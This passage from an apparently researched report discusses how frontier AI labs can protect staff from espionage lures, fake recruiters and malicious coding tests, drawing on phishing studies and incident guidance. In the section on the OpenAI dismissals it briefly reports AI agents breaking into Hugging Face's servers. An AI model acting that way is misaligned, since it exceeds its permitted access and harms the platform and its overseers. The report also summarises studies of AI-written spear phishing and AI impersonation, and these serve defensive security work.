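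A key protects the login but not necessarily a browser session that an intruder steals afterwards, as in the DMM case. RAND therefore wants labs to ask for the key again at every sensitive action, or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check. Under plans that Anthropic published in 2024, an employee who needed access to the weights would have to use a hardware device, give a reason and get another employee's approval, and the access would be temporary.

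Malware on the employee's computer could wait for a genuine tap and then act in the employee's name, so the lab also has to control what runs on that computer. Frequent prompts also weaken the protection, because people who tap a key a hundred times a day stop thinking about what they are approving.

### Egress limits

An egress limit slows down a thief who has already got past the other protections. Sending one terabyte takes about nine days at 10 megabits a second, compared with a little over two hours at 1 gigabit a second.

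A thief may not need the full terabyte of model weights. RAND points out that a model can perform reasonably well with only 4 bits per weight, and that part of a model might be dangerous by itself. It advises labs to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the full file.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Time to copy a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
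| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 5 percent of the file's size a year, RAND's example for SL4 | 20 years | 2 years |

Nine days to copy a model would give an alert security team time to react, but a bandwidth limit doesn't detect the theft. RAND's example limit for SL4 is nearly 800 times lower than 10 megabits a second, so the model might be obsolete by the time a thief finished copying it.

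At SL3, RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out up to one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a terabyte. RAND also recommends a hard limit on the number of people with this allowance, for example 50. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could remove 100 gigabytes in two months and a terabyte in 20. A lab should therefore limit and monitor the total taken out as well as each person's share.

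RAND recommends hardware limits from SL4 upwards because they are harder to remove than software limits. A program that has control of a server can change a software setting, but it can't increase the capacity of a cable.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate use. Under the draft SL5 standard, for example, any transfer above the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres.

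### What labs are doing

AI labs are hiring many more people to look for spies. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up to mid-November, after 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, after nine in 2025. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports these figures, which Reuters compiled using workforce data from Revelio Labs. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. However, Revelio has to judge from the outside which jobs count as counterintelligence, and both labs have also been growing quickly overall.

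The job advertisements give a better idea of what the new staff do. 虎嗅网 reports that in early 2024 OpenAI wanted an insider risk investigator with at least three years' experience. By November 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, who would actively search for threats from employees, outsiders and suppliers. Anthropic advertised for an engineer to track hacking groups that target AI labs, and for an investigator whose duties include assessing outside threats to employees. The Anthropic investigator's job is the closest of these to a direct defence against recruitment lures, because it includes a reason to ask who has been contacting staff even when nobody has broken a rule.

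Labs are also dividing up their offices. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separates private meeting rooms from public ones, according to Constantin, summarising reporting by the *Financial Times*. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. These barriers limit what a colleague or visitor can overhear, but they might not have stopped the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a meeting room he had no authority to use. The Justice Department alleges that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, Ma reports. That contact, if it happened, would not show that anyone abroad recruited him or asked for the recordings.

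Anthropic has warned investors about job applicants with false identities, a threat that falls under what RAND calls "candidate placement" (getting an agent hired). Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors insider risk.

A lab's suppliers can undermine this work. 虎嗅网 describes a test in which the security company Cathedral examined outside software that Anthropic used for personnel, customer and IT records. In under 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agents reached meeting notes, employees' pay, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the test affected a limited number of systems and did not reach weights or code. But the personnel data would show a fake recruiter who works at the lab and what they earn, which is much of what the recruiter needs to make a believable offer.

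Senior managers are difficult to protect because they can overrule the people protecting them. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told *Fortune* that by the time a security specialist raises concerns about a relationship, the executive may be too emotionally invested to listen. He recommends giving others a way to intervene. RAND similarly recommends, at SL4, giving the security team enough power to refuse compromises on security that company leaders want.

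Close monitoring can also make employees less willing to talk to the security team. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers denied leaking and wrote that their dismissal was eroding the company's open culture. OpenAI said the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns. An employee who saw colleagues lose their jobs after a leak investigation may hesitate to admit having discussed work with a stranger. A lab can reduce that fear by promising not to punish people for answering an approach if they report it promptly.

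### What governments could add

Former officials told the US House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). If they are right, a lab cannot assume that the government will spot a fake recruiter first and warn the target.

The labs' advisers and security staff now include many former government officials. OpenAI's board has a former head of the National Security Agency, and Anthropic's national security advisory council has a former deputy director of the CIA. These people have experience and contacts, but they can't give the labs the government's files or legal powers.

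Thiergart and colleagues list three ways to close that gap: classified contracts that would let lab staff obtain government clearances, arrangements for sharing information, and new laws. Clearances would allow deeper checks, but they take time and could exclude many of the foreign researchers labs depend on. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5 and includes personnel security among the areas that need work.

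Sharing information would be quicker and interfere less with research. OpenAI learned about the SweetSpecter emails from an outside source and could then contact the targeted employees. A security agency that is already tracking a fake consultancy could give every lab the consultancy's name. Without a warning, a lab has to wait for an employee to become suspicious and report the approach.

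## Experiments on whether people can be trained to spot lures

Several large employers have tested the kind of training that RAND recommends from SL2 upwards by sending staff simulated phishing emails and counting who clicked. Training made little difference in the best-designed experiments. None of the experiments involved a recruiter, so they are only indirect evidence about recruitment lures.

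### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an experiment on 19,789 employees of a large medical centre in California. The centre randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, employees who clicked on the link saw one of four versions of a training page. In the fifth, the control group, they saw an error message that did not mention phishing. Without random assignment, one group might have contained more careful people, whose caution would have looked like an effect of training.

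On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered much more, with the least effective of the ten fooling 1.8 percent of recipients and the most effective fooling 30.8 percent. By the end, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once, and hundreds of them had ignored seven emails before clicking on the eighth.

More than half of visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click on a later lure than those who left one unfinished. The lesson may have helped them, but people who finish one may also be more careful to begin with. All employees also had to take a general security course every year, and Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently someone had taken it and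 whether they clicked.

The title of UC San Diego's announcement, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, slightly overstates the result, because the training pages did prevent some clicks. Ho and colleagues still think an organisation with a limited budget would probably gain more from technical measures such as hardware-bound logins.

### An earlier trial in which training backfired

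*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) had already reported a worse result. For the study, a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees were shown an optional training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times in total, while the half that received no training clicked 3,087 times.

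The page may have reassured people too much. Of the employees who remembered seeing it, 43 percent said in a questionnaire that it had made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

Warnings worked much better. The company showed two-thirds of the employees a short or detailed warning above the simulated emails, and both kinds reduced clicks by about two-thirds. It did not put these warnings on genuine emails that looked suspicious, so some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. Work email is the only place a lab could add such warnings.

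### Studies that favour training

Training looks more effective in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which followed an organisation through 12 months of simulated phishing emails with immediate feedback. The share of staff who fell for them dropped from 8.5 percent in January to 2.8 percent in August, then averaged 4.2 percent in the last quarter. But the whole workforce appears to have received the training, so there was no untrained comparison group, and easier emails could have produced the same drop. The study's figures on new employees may be more useful to a fast-growing lab. When new employees made up less than 10 percent of the workforce, they accounted for about a quarter of successful attacks.

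Training also helped in many earlier experiments, but these often took place in laboratories with volunteers. In one that Ho and colleagues cite, participants spent 15 minutes on the material, far longer than almost any employee at the medical centre did. Training may therefore work on people who pay attention to it, which most employees do not do at work. Lain and others tested training again with different content and incentives in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). According to Ho and colleagues, training brought a small improvement in that study, but an email that only warned staff about the consequences of failing another test worked equally well.

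A newer study suggests that what the training page says still matters. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 19,341 university employees who received simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one email, 20 percent clicked on the next, compared with 9 percent of those who had not clicked. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people. The rest largely disappeared when the training page urged people to report suspicious messages. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so these estimates depend on statistical adjustments rather than a randomly chosen control group.

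### How staff reports help

Lain and colleagues also found that employees were good at detecting attacks as a group. The company had added a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10 percent of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. The researchers estimated that an attack on 100 employees would produce 8 to 25 reports, very probably including one in the first five minutes.

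Employees also used the button to report real attacks, and over the last five months their reports led the researchers to 252 large phishing campaigns. About two-thirds of all reports were correct, and an automatic filter sorted out most of the rest, so the IT department had to examine only about 1.5 emails a day. Employees who heard back after a correct report later reported more.

A recruiter who approaches only a few people is harder to catch this way. SweetSpecter and TA419 each approached fewer than ten known targets in their AI campaigns. If five people receive a message and each is as likely to report it as the company's employees were, the chance of at least one report is between 34 and 76 percent. The chance is probably lower for messages to private accounts, which have no button for reporting them to the employer's security team.

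Lain and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to software companies. Encouragingly for a lab, though, employees who used computers for varied office work reported 22 percent of the simulated emails, at least twice the rate of the company's other staff.

### Messages written by AI

Two field experiments compared AI-written emails with human-written ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested 101 people, recruited mostly around universities and randomly divided into four groups. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 staff of a German university. The table gives the share of people who clicked.

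| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Tailored by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI with human help | 56% | not tested |

The percentages in the two columns are not directly comparable. Heiding and colleagues' participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so they had reason to expect messages from strangers. Each group had only about 25 people, too few to show whether AI or human experts did better. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same experiment and figures.

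In the German test, the university warned staff to expect simulated phishing, which probably lowered all the rates. People still did better than AI at tailoring emails, but only 99 employees received a human-tailored one, and the researchers used small AI models that ran on their own computers. Current models are far more capable, so the gap may have narrowed.

AI's main advantage in this experiment was cost. A researcher needed almost 12 hours to prepare 100 tailored emails, while the AI system produced them for about three cents each. Labs can therefore no longer assume that only their most senior staff will receive tailored messages.

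Smaller studies suggest which messages people find believable:

- Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. Each extra level raised the odds that they would choose to open the link by 28 percent, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The workers knew that the emails were fake.
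- *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) found no clear difference between text messages by AI and by people in a test with 25 participants. They said they would probably click on 38 percent of the job-related messages, compared with 19 percent of those about hobbies.

A mistake about someone's work is thus a useful clue, but accurate knowledge of it does not show that a recruiter is genuine.

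### False profiles and fake job offers

Experiments on false profiles are fewer and smaller. In *Less is More* (2020), participants judged fake job offers, some made to look like ordinary emails and others like LinkedIn messages. The LinkedIn versions deceived participants significantly more often, because participants trusted messages from a professional network more than email. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers showed the offers in a fixed order and left some unintended clues in them. Participants also described their own habits poorly. Of those who said they paid a lot of attention to a sender's address, only 36 percent had mentioned it when explaining their earlier judgements. A lab that asks staff after a course whether they now check senders may therefore get a misleading answer.

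*The Security of Organizations and Individuals in Online Social Networks* (2016) describes a 2010 demonstration in which researchers created accounts on several social networks for a fictional woman named Robin Sage. Within about a month, she had hundreds of contacts, some of whom shared sensitive information. The demonstration had no comparison group, so it shows only that such a profile can deceive people.

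The experiment most similar to a recruiter slowly building trust is about romance scams. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people exchange WhatsApp messages for a week with two partners, one a person and the other an AI system posing as a person. On the last day, each partner suggested installing a harmless app. Forty-six percent of participants installed it when the AI suggested it, compared with 18 percent when the person did.

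This does not establish that AI is more persuasive than people, because the partners recommended different apps and the human partners had only six hours of training. Participants also knew they were in a university study, so they may have assumed any app was safe. Still, after a week of friendly messages, some participants installed a program at someone's request, which is close to what a malicious coding test requires.

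### What clicks on single emails do not measure

Clicking on an email takes a few seconds, but Lazarus's fake recruiters sometimes talked to a target for weeks. By the time a recruiter sends a link, the target may like them and have told them a lot.

The target may also want the job. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) reports a survey of 91 people at a university, 37 of whom had come across a suspicious job or internship offer in the past year. Sixteen of those 37 had paid money in connection with it, although respondents generally rated their awareness of scams as moderate to high. Victims may have been more willing than others to answer the survey, so it does not give a reliable success rate for such offers. It does show, however, that people who consider themselves well informed can still pay for a false opportunity.

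Click rates can overstate or understate the danger. They overstate it when a click leads to a fake login page that can't defeat the employee's security key. They also don't count an engineer who explains a training method in a fake job interview without clicking on anything.

The staged approaches that RAND suggests would test the real threat more directly. But if these approaches were job offers, the lab would also learn which employees were willing to leave, and staff would have good reason to object to that.

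### Why a 1 percent risk per person is not low enough

If a fake recruiter approaches 100 employees and each has a 1 percent chance of falling for it, the chance that all 100 resist is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one person falls for it is therefore about 63 percent. For *n* people who each have a risk *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This calculation assumes that one person's response neither affects nor helps to predict another's.

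Halving each person's risk to 0.5 percent lowers the result to about 39 percent. Such a reduction would be a much larger relative improvement than the training at UC San Diego Health achieved, but the lab would still be in serious danger if one mistake were enough to cause a theft. If the recruiter then approached 200 people instead of 100, the chance would return to 63 percent. For the chance to stay below 5 percent with 100 people, each person's risk would have to be about one in 2,000. These individual risks are assumed, since nobody has measured the real ones at a lab.

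Real outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because a convincing message raises everyone's risk at once. Suppose nine out of ten campaigns fool nobody, while the tenth gives each of the 100 employees a 10 percent chance of falling for it. Each person's average risk is still 1 percent, but the chance that a campaign fools at least one person falls to about 10 percent. But a campaign that does succeed fools about ten people instead of one or two.

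If ten people in a group of 100 each have a 10 percent chance of falling for a lure, and the other 90 have none, the chance that at least one person falls for it is about 65 percent, assuming they respond independently. A lab could protect those ten more closely if it knew who they were, but the employees who clicked after ignoring seven emails show how hard they would be to identify.

One employee's report can also protect others. If the fifth of 100 people approached tells the security team, the team can warn the remaining 95 before they reply.

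## What the cases share, and how to protect staff

In most of the published cases, a stranger wrote to someone through a channel the employer could not see and asked for something ordinary in that person's profession, such as a coding test for a developer, a lecture for an engineer or comments on a draft for a policy analyst. The table compares these approaches with Linwei Ding's case, in which the job offer was genuine.

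| Case | Pretext | Channel | What was sought | What was lost | What stopped it, or could have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter, 2024 | ChatGPT user with a technical problem | Work and personal email | Probably non-public information about AI | Nothing, according to OpenAI | Mail filter on work accounts; an outside tip |
| TA419, 2026 | Committee seat or request for comment | Email | Passwords to policy experts' mailboxes | Not disclosed | One target asked colleagues; passkeys could have blocked the fake login |
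| Security researchers, 2021 | Joint research | Social media and a blog | Probably unpublished software flaws | Several computers compromised | A separate machine for strangers' files and websites |
| Spanish aerospace company, 2022 | Job at Meta with a coding test | LinkedIn | Company secrets | Not disclosed | Keeping the test off the work computer |
| Contagious Interview, since 2023 | Developer job with a test or video interview | Social media, job sites | Mostly cryptocurrency | Funds or credentials from about 7,000 wallets in eight months | An isolated machine |
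| DMM Bitcoin, 2024 | Coding test for a supplier's employee | LinkedIn | Cryptocurrency | $308 million | Confirming the transfer outside the supplier's system |
| GE Aviation, 2017–18 | Paid lecture in China | LinkedIn, then meetings | Fan-blade technology | The attempt to get the technology failed | The FBI, with the engineer's help |
| Dickson Yeo, 2018–19 | Paid consulting reports | Job advertisements, networking site, events | Non-public government information | Several reports, one on the F-35 | Yeo's arrest; an earlier report by a writer |
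| Shapour Moinian, 2015–20 | Consulting work | Online, then meetings | Aircraft technology | A contractor's proprietary information | Reporting the first offer |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Genuine post at a start-up | Email | No proven request for secrets | More than 1,000 Google documents | Narrower access; earlier discovery of his outside work |

The attempts that failed did so partly because someone besides the target got involved. An outside organisation warned OpenAI, Alex Engler asked other people in his field about TA419's invitation, and the FBI approached the GE engineer. This pattern may be weaker than it looks, because people who delete a suspicious message rarely appear in public reports, but it is still a good reason to make it easy for staff to ask for help.

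### Running a program and sharing a secret

The cases differ most clearly in what the target had to do. Lazarus needed the Spanish employee to run a program, while Xu and Yeo needed people to explain or write down what they knew. A lab needs different protections against each approach.

A lab can limit the damage if an employee runs a malicious program. It can keep model weights off staff laptops, accept logins only from computers it manages, and require a second person to approve any copying of the weights. These controls work even if the employee fully believes the recruiter. Passkeys do too, and they could have blocked TA419's fake login page.

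None of these controls stops an engineer from describing a training method over coffee. The main protection is knowing beforehand which subjects are off limits. The University of Portsmouth's *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause* reports that 22 percent of the British professionals surveyed did not understand what counts as confidential information, so telling staff to protect "sensitive information" is not enough. A lab can give each team a short list of examples, such as unpublished training methods, failed experiments and hardware plans, and name someone to answer questions about borderline cases before a talk or an interview.

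There is also less time to intervene in a malicious test, which can give an intruder access within minutes, so the security team needs to hear about it the same day. Persuasion usually takes months and several requests, so colleagues have more chances to help. But the target may become more reluctant to come forward with each payment or favour, as one of Yeo's writers did after writing a single report.

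Some operations combine the two methods. Xu, for example, began with a lecture and ended by asking for a work computer. An employee who has learned to look only for suspicious files may relax during the early conversations. Even employees who are careful about what they say may open a file sent later.

### A job offer followed by a coding test

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab receives a LinkedIn message from a recruiter for a small AI company. The salary is normal for the field. After a pleasant call, the recruiter sends a link to a software project and asks the engineer to fix a bug in it by the next day. A genuine recruiter could do all of this.

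The engineer should first check the recruiter. In its Think Before You Link campaign, CPNI advises checking the person and the company they claim to work for, and warns that shared contacts do not prove someone is genuine. In its version of the campaign, the FBI tells people to accept online contacts only from those they know or whose identity they have verified.

The check should use a route the recruiter did not supply. *Avoiding phishing attacks* (2018), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests using another route to verify the identity of a sender who seems important before acting on an email. A telephone number in the recruiter's message could lead to an accomplice, and Lazarus has pushed fake company websites to the top of search results. A former colleague who now works at the company is a better source. The engineer should ask whether the named person recruits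 for the company and whether the company sent this test, because an impostor may be using a real recruiter's name.

With a new company, there may be nobody to ask. The engineer could contact an investor the company names, again through an independently known address. If that also fails, the offer may still be real, but the engineer has good reason not to run the test. Even a successful check does not prove the offer is safe, since MI5 has warned about apparently genuine headhunters who were working for Chinese intelligence.

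UK government guidance is stricter and tells people never to reply, click on a link or open an attachment immediately unless they are certain the message is authentic, even if it seems urgent. A job seeker who followed this literally would miss genuine offers, because they often can't be certain before replying. Replying is much less risky than opening a file, so the engineer can reply and ask for more time.

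### Where to take the test

An engineer who feels able to spot malicious code by reading it can still start the malware just by opening the project in a code editor, as some of the fake tests from 2026 showed. The FBI's *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks* (2024) warns that even people well versed in cybersecurity can be vulnerable.

According to CPO Magazine, the FBI recommends rejecting any pre-employment test that requires running code on a company device. A personal laptop with access to work accounts is also unsafe, so the engineer should run the test on a device with no work logins. This could be a wiped spare laptop or, as the Japanese authorities suggested after the DMM theft, a virtual machine. The engineer should not sign in to any of their usual accounts on that device.

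ZeroSecurity goes further and warns against downloading any files or GitHub packages from people met on professional networking sites. That is the safest course for someone who does not need the job. People who do need it would have to turn down many real hiring tests, but they can ask to discuss a problem on a call instead, which should be little trouble for a genuine employer.

A lab could keep a few clean laptops for staff to borrow without giving a reason, and wipe them after each loan. Because staff could also use them to open files from conference contacts or unfamiliar collaborators, borrowing one would not reveal a job search. The laptops must stay off the lab's internal network. This would cost a few thousand dollars and take some staff time, which is very little for a frontier lab.

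### Reporting without blame

If the check fails or the test behaves oddly, the engineer should tell the security team at once. The report should include the recruiter's profile, the messages, when the engineer opened anything, and on which device. Screenshots help because the recruiter may delete the account. The engineer should not forward the project, since a colleague might open it.

Many people will not report an incident if they expect to be punished, so NCSC advises employers not to punish staff who get caught out. It also asks employers whether staff know what to do with unusual requests and where to get help. A written promise is more reassuring than a manager saying that everyone makes mistakes. It can state that the lab will not discipline anyone for answering a recruiter, taking a test or falling for a deception, provided they report it promptly and honestly.

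Such a promise needs limits that staff can understand in advance. It should not protect someone who deliberately copied secrets, as Ding did. Late reports are harder to set rules for. Someone who has already written two paid papers for a fake consultancy has good reason to fear the consequences, but the lab still wants to hear from them before they write a third. The lab can promise to treat a voluntary late report more leniently than a case it discovers itself, without promising complete immunity. It can't promise immunity from prosecution, so the employee may need independent legal advice.

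Whoever receives the report should have no say over the engineer's pay or promotion. They should also tell the engineer what happened next, because feedback encouraged further reports in Lain and colleagues' experiment.

### What the security team does next

If the engineer has only received messages, the security team can compare them with earlier reports and warn other staff without naming the engineer. It can also alert the company whose name the recruiter used and report the profile to LinkedIn and the authorities. If several people report the same recruiter, the lab learns that someone is targeting it.

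If the test has run, the team has to assume the device is unsafe. According to ZeroSecurity, the FBI recommends immediately isolating a possibly compromised device, contacting the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and notifying local police. Isolating the device means disconnecting it from every network. It is better not to switch it off straight away, because that would erase evidence in its memory.

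Next, the team should end all open sessions on the engineer's accounts and replace the passwords and access keys from a different computer. A stolen session may keep working after a password change. The team should then look for anything done in the engineer's name since the test, including changes to code, new access permissions and requests to move data. It should also check for account activity while the engineer's computer was off, as the Japanese alert advises. The team should keep watching for weeks, because the hackers in the DMM case did not use the stolen session straight away.

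A personal device complicates this work because the lab usually has no right to search it. The team can secure the engineer's work accounts without touching the device, then ask for the engineer's consent to examine it. Staff would report fewer incidents if the lab insisted on reading everything on their devices.

If the engineer talked about work during the call, the team needs to know which subjects came up and how much detail the recruiter got. It can then warn the affected project without naming the engineer. The engineer should not keep talking to the recruiter to gather evidence unless law enforcement asks. David Zheng did so in the GE case only under the FBI's direction.

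A lab also needs to know whether its reporting system works. The senior managers' pack from CPNI and its successor sets aside 12 weeks for a live awareness campaign and four more to evaluate it, including its reporting statistics. A lab could track how many approaches staff report, how quickly they report them, and how many they disclose only after something goes wrong. Managers should not treat a rise in reports after a campaign as a failure.

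### Advice for independent researchers

An independent safety researcher has to do the security team's work with much less time and money. The cheapest useful step is to protect the main email account with a passkey, because anyone who controls that account can reset many other passwords. The next is to use a separate device for coding tests and unfamiliar files. An old laptop is enough if it holds no drafts or passwords and has no access to a lab's systems.

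Researchers also need someone to ask about strange messages. A few people in the same field can agree to look at one another's messages, and to use a known phone number to confirm any unexpected request that appears to come from one of them. This is an informal version of what Engler did. The arrangement works only if members feel able to ask about a very flattering invitation that may be fake.

Researchers can report a suspicious profile without going through an employer. They can report it directly to CPNI or to the networking site, and individuals in the United States can contact the FBI. The Think Before You Link app is also meant for members of the public, according to the UK government's *New app to counter malicious approaches online*. An agency may not reply to a single report or investigate it, so the researcher should change passwords without waiting for an answer.

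Outside researchers who hold a lab's unpublished results or have early access to its models should ask for a security contact when the collaboration begins. If a researcher later runs a suspicious file and tells that contact, the lab can suspend shared access within minutes. Suspending access may delay a project, and a researcher who depends on the lab's goodwill may worry about seeming careless. Labs can reduce that worry by extending their no-blame promise to outside collaborators. Funders can help by treating a second laptop as a normal research expense.

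Before starting paid writing, the researcher can ask for a contract and the final client's name. If the client later offers more money for non-public information, the researcher should stop.

### Personal accounts and hidden job searches

Monitoring employees' personal accounts would be intrusive and would catch only some fake recruiters, even though they often use LinkedIn or private email. The lab would see messages about medical appointments, family arguments and contact with journalists or lawyers. A recruiter could avoid the monitoring by moving the conversation to an encrypted app, and staff with something to hide could open another account.

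A lab can do better by monitoring its own systems closely and leaving staff's private accounts alone. It can require managed devices for sensitive work, watch for unusual downloads, and let staff forward any private message they want checked. The lab will still never hear about some conversations, but it can reduce the damage they can do by limiting what each person knows and can copy.

Staff have good reason to hide job searches, since a manager who finds out may pass them over for a promotion or remove them from an important project. A lab can therefore let staff report a recruiter's approach to an outside adviser, who gives the lab the recruiter's details but not the employee's name.

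Anonymous reporting makes it harder to respond to malware, because the security team must know whose sessions to end. A lab also can't sensibly promise to ignore evidence that someone is copying files for a future employer. But it can promise that reporting a recruiter will not by itself lead to an investigation, reduced access or a conversation with the employee's manager. If it breaks that promise once, colleagues will probably hear about it.

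### Suspicion by national origin

Paying special attention to Chinese-born staff can do harm, as the US Justice Department's China Initiative shows. A lab may be tempted to do it because Xu generally chose people with connections to China. The department began the initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft. It included serious cases, such as Xu's prosecution, but prosecutors also pursued academics over undisclosed Chinese affiliations or funding, often without accusing them of passing on secrets. They charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

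The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had not found that prejudice drove its decisions, but he concluded that grouping cases under that name had contributed to a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The department continued to prosecute Chinese espionage, as it had said it would.

For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 tenured and tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. Of those who had won federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more.

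These figures do not isolate the programme's effect. Worried scientists may have been more willing to answer, and the survey took place during the pandemic, when hostility towards Asian Americans had also risen. The survey did not cover staff at AI companies. But frightened employees are less likely to report a suspicious contact, whatever caused their fear.

Ignoring whom recruiters prefer to target would not help these employees either. The lab can tell everyone that foreign services sometimes use a shared language, family ties or an invitation from a former university to recruit people, and offer extra advice to anyone who wants it. Investigations should start from conduct. Ding's undeclared company and his copying of documents were grounds for concern wherever he was born. Origin is also a poor way to find people at risk, since Yeo's known recruits were Americans with government jobs.

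Rules about foreign contacts can be unfair even when they apply to everyone, because someone with relatives abroad has far more contacts to report. A lab could require staff to report only people who ask about confidential work, offer payment or propose an outside role. This rule would have covered Zheng's invitation to Nanjing but not his visit to his family. The lab can also check whether its investigations disproportionately target one group, and have someone outside the security team review the reasons.

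### Security rules and safety concerns

Security rules can also make staff afraid to discuss the dangers of their employer's models, a worry that predates the recent cases. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. That year, current and former AI lab employees complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

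The dispute became much sharper when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October 2026 the company said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Two of the three had helped OpenAI investigate a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

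Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes the reasons the researchers say they were given. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. Wang was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied leaking it.

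In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that they followed the working norms of the time. They say internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed while Korbak worked on it. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three deny giving *The Information* details for an article about OpenAI's models, and they worry that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

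OpenAI rejects this account, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

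The main disagreement is whether the rules were clear and whether the researchers broke them. OpenAI has not published the evidence, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals, so outsiders cannot settle either question. A company may have good reasons not to publish details of a personnel investigation, but without them other employees have to guess what would get them dismissed. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the episode as evidence against letting labs oversee themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and naturally pays more attention to the danger of retaliation than to the danger of leaks.

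Wang's account matters most for staff who might report a mistake. She says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, that the executive's messages appeared alongside her own, and that IT staff did not remove the access when she asked. She says she accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. If OpenAI dismissed her for this alone, it punished the prompt reporting that a no-blame policy should encourage. The company says there was more than one violation, so her account does not establish that this was the only reason. But an employee who knows only her version may decide not to report clicking on the wrong file.

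### Rules that protect secrets and safety work

A lab can't let every employee decide alone which secrets to share with a stranger who claims to work on AI safety. TA419 impersonated AI policy experts to get this kind of access. But outside evaluators can't do useful work if staff are afraid to answer their questions. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Good rules would list the approved people, what they may discuss and through which channels, and would give staff a quick way to ask for an exception. The list would also help employees recognise impostors, because a real evaluator would be on it.

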